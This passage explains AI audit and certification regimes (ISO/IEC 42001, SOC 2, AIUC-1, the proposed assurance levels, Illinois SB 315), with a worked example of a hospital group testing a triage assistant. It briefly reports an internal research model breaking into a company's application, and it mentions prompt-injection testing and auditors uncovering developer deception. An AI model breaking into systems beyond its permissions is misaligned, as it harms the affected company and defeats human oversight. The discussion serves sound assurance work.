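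Brundage and colleagues argue more broadly that risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and governance, so testing a model in isolation can't support every claim about safety. They add that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. Anthropic's internal research model, which broke into a real company's application, is an example. A buyer testing Anthropic's products would never have encountered that model.

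A process also applies to models that don't exist yet. When Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, nobody could have tested Mythos 5, which launched in June 2026. But a rule that someone must confirm the test machines are offline would have applied to Mythos 5 from its first day. This helps a buyer signing a three-year contract, who will probably use several models the supplier hasn't built yet.

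Procedures written for older models can become inadequate. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several of developers' risk management practices, especially as risks now emerge earlier, during development. A company whose rules apply only at release may follow them fully and still have no rules covering months of internal use before it. Internal audits and management reviews should catch this if the reviewers know enough about the new models to see what has changed.

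### Following a process without understanding the system

People can follow a procedure correctly without understanding what they are approving. At the hiring company, a manager might approve 40 releases because each ratio was above 0.90. If the ratio falls from 0.99 to 0.91 over the year and nobody can explain why, the records will all be in order, but the company won't know whether the next release will be safe.

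Bodkin and colleagues think that staff not understanding what they build is becoming a serious problem at AI developers. They report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, meaning that the model did most of the task while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do this without understanding the work, and they argue that ISO/IEC 42001 covers whether management processes exist but not whether staff understand what they are building. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the standard requires people to be competent for their roles, although a competent engineer may still approve a change without reading it.

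One proposed remedy is a "comprehension audit", which resembles an oral examination. Auditors pick a piece of work, such as a change in how the company trains a model, and question the people responsible for up to about 90 minutes. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. If nobody can explain an important part, the company must pause any release that depends on it until someone can. Auditors can check a random sample instead of every change. If staff would fail on a quarter of the work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, though at a failure rate of 5% it would take 90.

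A certification auditor could borrow the idea on a small scale. The auditor could ask the manager who signed the release form what the age comparison does, which applicants it leaves out, and why the ratio fell, as well as checking the signature. This might take 20 minutes, and the auditor would often learn more from the answers than from another signed form.

Even in a full comprehension audit, Bodkin and colleagues don't expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because that is beyond the industry's current understanding. An engineer could therefore pass by explaining how the team built, tested and approved the ranking model, without being able to say why it ranks one applicant above another.

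## Choosing and combining forms of assurance

No single audit covers both how a company works and how its model behaves, so anyone who relies on an AI system must decide what evidence to ask for. Starting with the claim they need to verify makes more sense than starting with the certificates the supplier already holds.

### A procedure for choosing

A buyer, an insurer and a lawmaker can all work through the same steps.

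1. State the claim. "The supplier manages AI responsibly" is too vague to check. "The software shortlists older applicants at no less than 90% of the rate for younger ones, for the jobs we advertise" could turn out to be false.
2. Describe the harm if the claim is false. Consider who would suffer, how badly, whether anyone would notice, and whether anyone could undo the damage. An assistant that drafts meeting notes may need no audit at all.
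3. Name the evidence that could refute the claim. A missing sign-off would refute the claim that managers approve every release. But no number of complete release forms could reveal that a model ranks older applicants too low, so an audit of those forms can't support a claim about ranking.
4. Work out what access that evidence requires. A tester can submit job applications through an ordinary customer account. Reading release records takes the supplier's consent, and seeing a model that the developer uses only internally may take a law.
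5. Estimate how soon the result will go out of date. A finding about who is responsible for what may hold for a year. A finding about a model's behaviour holds until the model or its users change, which could be next week.

The choice of audit mostly follows from steps 3 and 5. If the evidence is in the supplier's records, a management-system audit is suitable, but a SOC 2 Type 2-style report is more suitable if it matters how often a control failed. If the evidence is in the model's output, somebody has to run a behavioural evaluation, preferably on the buyer's own data. If the result will go out of date before the next audit, the buyer also needs contract terms and monitoring.

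Insurers also have to consider that many clients could fail at once. If 200 insured hospitals use the same model, one bad update could lead to claims from all of them, so the insurer needs to know which clients share a model. Lawmakers often want to protect people who have no contract with the supplier. The law can force a company to give access or keep a product off the market, but it has to fit many kinds of company and is slow to change.

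### The four regimes side by side

| Question | AI management system | Financial statements | Information security | Product safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the assessor examine? | How an organisation manages AI | The figures in the accounts | Security controls, or a system under attack | The product, the maker's quality system, or both |
| Against what criteria? | ISO/IEC 42001 and the client's own limits | Accounting rules that others wrote | Anything from controls the client chose (SOC 2) to fixed rules (PCI DSS) | Legal requirements, often with numerical limits in standards |
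| On what evidence? | Interviews, observation, samples of records | Records, recalculation, replies from banks and customers | Samples of records, attempted break-ins | Laboratory tests, design files, factory audits |
| With what stated confidence? | None | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance for SOC 2, usually none for the rest | Usually none; the product meets the limits or fails |
| Who pays, and who supervises? | The client pays; an accreditation body supervises some certifiers | The company pays; a regulator inspects the auditors of listed companies | The client pays; supervision ranges from peer review to the card companies | The maker pays; a public authority supervises the notified body |
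| What follows from failure? | No certificate, but sales can continue | A published adverse opinion | Exceptions in a confidential report, no certificate, or penalties under a contract | The maker can't sell the product, or has to recall it |

Penetration tests and laboratory tests come closest to showing how an AI system behaves, but both need an agreed definition of failure. A buyer who can define failure for a particular use can get much better evidence than any of these regimes offers for AI in general.

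### A hospital group buys a triage assistant

Suppose a group of eight hospitals wants an AI triage assistant for its emergency departments. The assistant reads the nurse's notes and measurements such as pulse and blood pressure, and suggests how urgently a doctor should see the patient, but the nurse decides. The group treats 400,000 emergency patients a year, and about 1% of them, or 4,000, are critically ill. The supplier has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope names the assistant.

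| What the group wants to rely on | What could show that it is false | When the answer goes out of date | What to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier controls its releases and follows up incidents | An untested release, or a complaint that nobody investigated | After about a year | The certificate, with the audit report |
| The assistant rarely rates a critically ill patient as non-urgent | Misses among the group's own past patients | When the model or the patients change | A test before purchase and before each update |
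| Nurses notice when the assistant is wrong | Nurses accepting bad suggestions | When staff or the software's screens change | A supervised trial in one department |
| Patients' records stay private | A successful break-in, or late security patches | Within months | A SOC 2 Type 2 report and a penetration test |
| The model in use is the one the group tested | A version that doesn't match | At any update | A contract term, and a check of each version |
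| The assistant still works next winter | A rising number of misses | Every month | Monitoring |

For the certificate, outside auditors have already checked that the supplier assigns responsibility for the assistant, assesses the assistant's risks and effects on patients, audits itself and corrects nonconformities. The group should still read the audit report and the statement of applicability, but it doesn't need to send its own staff to repeat these checks. The group can't learn from the certificate how many critically ill patients the assistant misses, or how many misses the supplier considers acceptable.

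#### Testing before purchase

The supplier's overall accuracy figure won't help much either. If the group only wants to separate critically ill patients from the rest, an assistant that rated every patient as non-urgent would be right 99% of the time.

The group's senior doctors should therefore set a limit on misses, say 2% of critically ill patients. The group could then take 600 past patients who turned out to be critically ill and run the assistant on what the nurse knew when each one arrived. If the true miss rate were 2%, the assistant would miss 12 on average and would have only about a 4% chance of missing six or fewer. So if it misses six or fewer, the group can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%.

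The result depends on some choices that a certification auditor would probably not examine. Doctors should use later records to decide which patients were critically ill, without seeing the assistant's ratings. The group also needs a sample of other patients, because an assistant that rated everyone as urgent would miss no critically ill patients but would be useless. It should withhold the test cases from the supplier as far as possible, so that nobody can tune the model to them. And if 60 of the 600 patients needed an interpreter, then even if the assistant missed none of those 60, the group could conclude only that the miss rate for such patients is below about 5%.

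A test on past records can't show what nurses will do with the suggestions. The group could first run the assistant for a month without showing nurses its ratings, then let one department use it while a senior nurse reviews a sample of decisions. Even with a miss rate below 2%, the assistant could make care worse if nurses accept low ratings for patients they would otherwise have worried about.

#### Contract terms and monitoring

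The contract should require the supplier to give 30 days' notice of any model change and let the group rerun its test before the new version is put into use. It should also give the group access to logs, incident reports within a day, and the right to go back to the previous version or end the contract without penalty. The supplier should have to tell the group if the certification body suspends its certificate, and why, because the certification body doesn't have to give the reason.

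The group has about 333 critically ill patients a month. If the assistant misses 1% of them, it will miss about three in a typical month. Suppose the group investigates any month with eight or more misses. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every four years, but if the miss rate tripled to 3%, the group would have a 78% chance of noticing in the first month. A single hospital has only about 42 such patients a month, so a fault that affects one site would take much longer to detect.

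The group must count the assistant's own suggestions, including those that nurses corrected. Otherwise, good nurses will hide the decline of a bad model.

### AIUC-1, a scheme that also tests the AI

Some schemes combine a review of the supplier's controls with tests of the AI. One example is AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a file. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded start-up, launched it in 2025. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, the certification has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

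AIUC runs the technical tests, while an audit firm that the supplier chooses collects the other evidence and writes the report. Schellman was the first such firm. Sensiba, which has provisional approval, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC must repeat the technical tests at least every three months.

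The accounting firm KPMG (2026) had one of its own AI agents certified in August. The agent went through more than 900 tests, covering invented facts, harmful content, high-risk subjects and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material an agent reads. KPMG told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

This is much more direct evidence about an AI system than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit normally produces, but 900 tests can't rule out infrequent failures. If the tests were divided equally among six kinds of failure, each kind got 150. A tester who finds no failures in 150 tests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 2%, and only for prompts like those tested. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, claimed more than a sample of tests can support when it announced that its own certification "validates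 that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work.

AIUC-1 also gives suppliers a lot of freedom. Zeltser points out that it doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. Suppliers can satisfy some of the safety and society controls with documents alone. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, model versions and tools the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

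The hospital group could use an AIUC-1 report to learn whether a patient's typed message could manipulate the triage assistant, but the group would still need its own test on 600 patients.

#### AIUC's commercial interest

AIUC writes the framework, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also helps clients prepare. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team looks for gaps and then works with the client to fix them, which takes about four to eight weeks. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certification bodies from giving their clients this kind of help.

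According to Zeltser, the critic Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. This argument has some merit, since an ordinary certification body does not directly lose money when a certified client's product fails. But the incentive covers only harms that lead to an insurance claim. For example, a patient who waited too long because of a bad rating may never find out why. A client that buys the certificate without the insurance also pays AIUC a fee without exposing it to a claim. A buyer should therefore ask whether the supplier is insured for the use in question, up to what amount, and who would bear the loss.

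#### The AICPA's pilot

Bramwell reports that in October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certification as launched, but according to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, it is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

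Accountants already add other requirements to SOC 2 reports, in what are called SOC 2+ reports. Cherry Bekaert, an accounting firm, gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law. A combined AI report in the same format could be very useful if it listed each test with its result, as a Type 2 report does. The accountants would also be subject to licensing and peer review, which would add some outside supervision that AIUC-1 lacks on its own.

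The AI criteria would still come from AIUC, and the AICPA now has its own reasons to want the scheme to succeed. A buyer who receives one of the pilot reports should ask who ran the technical tests, whether they will be repeated every quarter, and whether the report includes the tests the agent failed.

### Assurance levels for frontier developers

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor AIUC-1 was designed for a company whose unreleased models could do serious damage. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of such companies. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

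| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Enough to assess mainly a particular system | Heavy | Matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Deep access to non-public information about systems and the company's processes | Less | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Wider, covering all relevant systems, processes and risks | Less again | Not yet feasible |
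| AAL-4 | Enough to uncover significant deception | The auditor can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

AAL-1 is the recommended starting point for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 is recommended for the companies closest to the state of the art. According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary of the proposal, auditors at AAL-2 and above would spend at least several months with a company and have authority to interview its staff. Certification auditors also interview staff and read governance records, but those at the hiring-software company had only 12 auditor days. METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim seems closer to AAL-1, because the reviewers worked from the company's own report.

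An audit's assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditor examined the company, not how safe the company is. A developer could receive a very critical report from an AAL-2 audit, so buyers learn little about a company's safety if it advertises its level without the findings.

The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of this kind, and two co-authors work at AIUC. They have an interest in more auditing, but they are open about its limits. The levels let readers compare audits in a way that ISO/IEC 42001 certificates do not.

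### The Illinois audit requirement

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to let outsiders audit their safety work. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first American state law to require this.

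The requirement applies to large frontier developers, so it probably would not cover the hiring-software company or the triage supplier, though the models they build on might come from a developer it does cover. The hospital group would learn very little about triage from an audit of that developer.

Anyone using these audits should check the Act's provisions on criteria, independence and publication. If auditors compare a developer only with its own safety framework, two developers could pass with very different limits, just as two companies can under ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor that may also sell the developer advice has a reason to be lenient. If outsiders see only a summary, they will need to know who decided what to leave out.

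### Who should supervise and pay AI auditors

Once a law requires an audit, many companies will look for the cheapest and easiest one, so supervision becomes more important. The proposals differ in how much power they give the government.

| Proposal | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A voluntary checklist | Evaluators show that they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency | Nobody has to use it |
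| An accreditation programme | The field certifies auditors at several levels and in specialities | The field would be judging its own members |
| A body modelled on the PCAOB | A non-profit sets standards that the government approves, and can revoke an auditor's accreditation | It needs agreed standards and steady political support |
| Licensed private regulators | The government requires developers to have a licensed private body verify their compliance | Developers may choose the most lenient body |

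The AI Evaluator Forum already has a checklist called AEF-1, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who build the system. Brundage and colleagues proposed the accreditation programme and the PCAOB-style body, which they see as complementary. They hope that a non-profit could keep up with the private sector while having the authority of government approval. Bodkin and colleagues, who include Hadfield, attribute the proposal for licensed regulators to Hadfield and Clark (2026).

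A PCAOB-style body seems the best of these for frontier developers, because it could inspect the auditors' files and publish what it finds. It would need to start with narrow standards, for instance on access and evidence, because there is no agreement on how an AI model should behave in general. Licensed regulators could work too, but only if the government regularly checks their work and takes licences away from those that fail.

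#### Payment

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, and standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They would also require a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

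The Gujarat trial tested one such way, assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. Frontier AI developers could pay a levy into a similar fund, and the supervisory body could assign auditors and pay them from it. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because only a few firms may be qualified to audit a given developer, and some of them will have worked for it recently.

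A buyer can avoid this conflict of interest on a small scale by paying for the test. When the hospital group tests the system on its own 600 cases, nobody involved depends on the supplier for income.

#### Cost

Suppose an AAL-2 audit takes eight people four months, at $30,000 per person per month. It would cost $960,000, which is a small expense for a developer with billions of dollars in revenue but could ruin a company of ten people. Cost is therefore a strong objection to requiring the same audit from every AI supplier, though not to auditing frontier developers. A small supplier of a high-stakes product could do better with a narrow test that its customers share. If 20 hospital groups agreed on one set of triage cases, each would pay a twentieth of the cost of preparing them but would still need to check that the cases resembled its own patients.

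#### Shortage of auditors

If auditing each developer takes 32 person-months, ten developers would require about 27 auditors working full-time for a year, and 500 companies would require more than 1,300. Even 27 could be hard to find, because AI companies pay very well for the skills auditors need. Requiring former employees to wait before auditing would leave even fewer candidates, since the people who best understand how a frontier developer works have often recently left one. Because independence and expertise conflict here, a short waiting period with full disclosure may be better than a long one that leaves no qualified auditors.

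Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms form consortia or hire subcontractors to fill gaps in their expertise, and that they automate audit procedures where feasible. They also propose legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research if auditors follow good practice. These measures would help, but if a law suddenly required hundreds of deep audits, the audits would probably be shallow. It would be more sensible to start with the few companies whose failures would do the most damage.

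#### Box-ticking

SOC 2 audits with identical reports and tests show how an audit can become routine. Brundage and colleagues list the danger of a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges for their own proposal.

To keep standards high, they recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of audits and auditors, and that policymakers set up the PCAOB-style body. Within each audit, fixed tests are the easiest to turn into a routine, but buyers need some of them to compare suppliers. A scheme could keep a short list of fixed tests and reserve part of each audit for tests that the auditor chooses and doesn't announce in advance.

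Supervisors could also add backchecks like those in Gujarat and publish how often the results differed. Auditors would have a good reason to run the age comparison and the 600 triage cases properly if they knew that someone else might rerun them.
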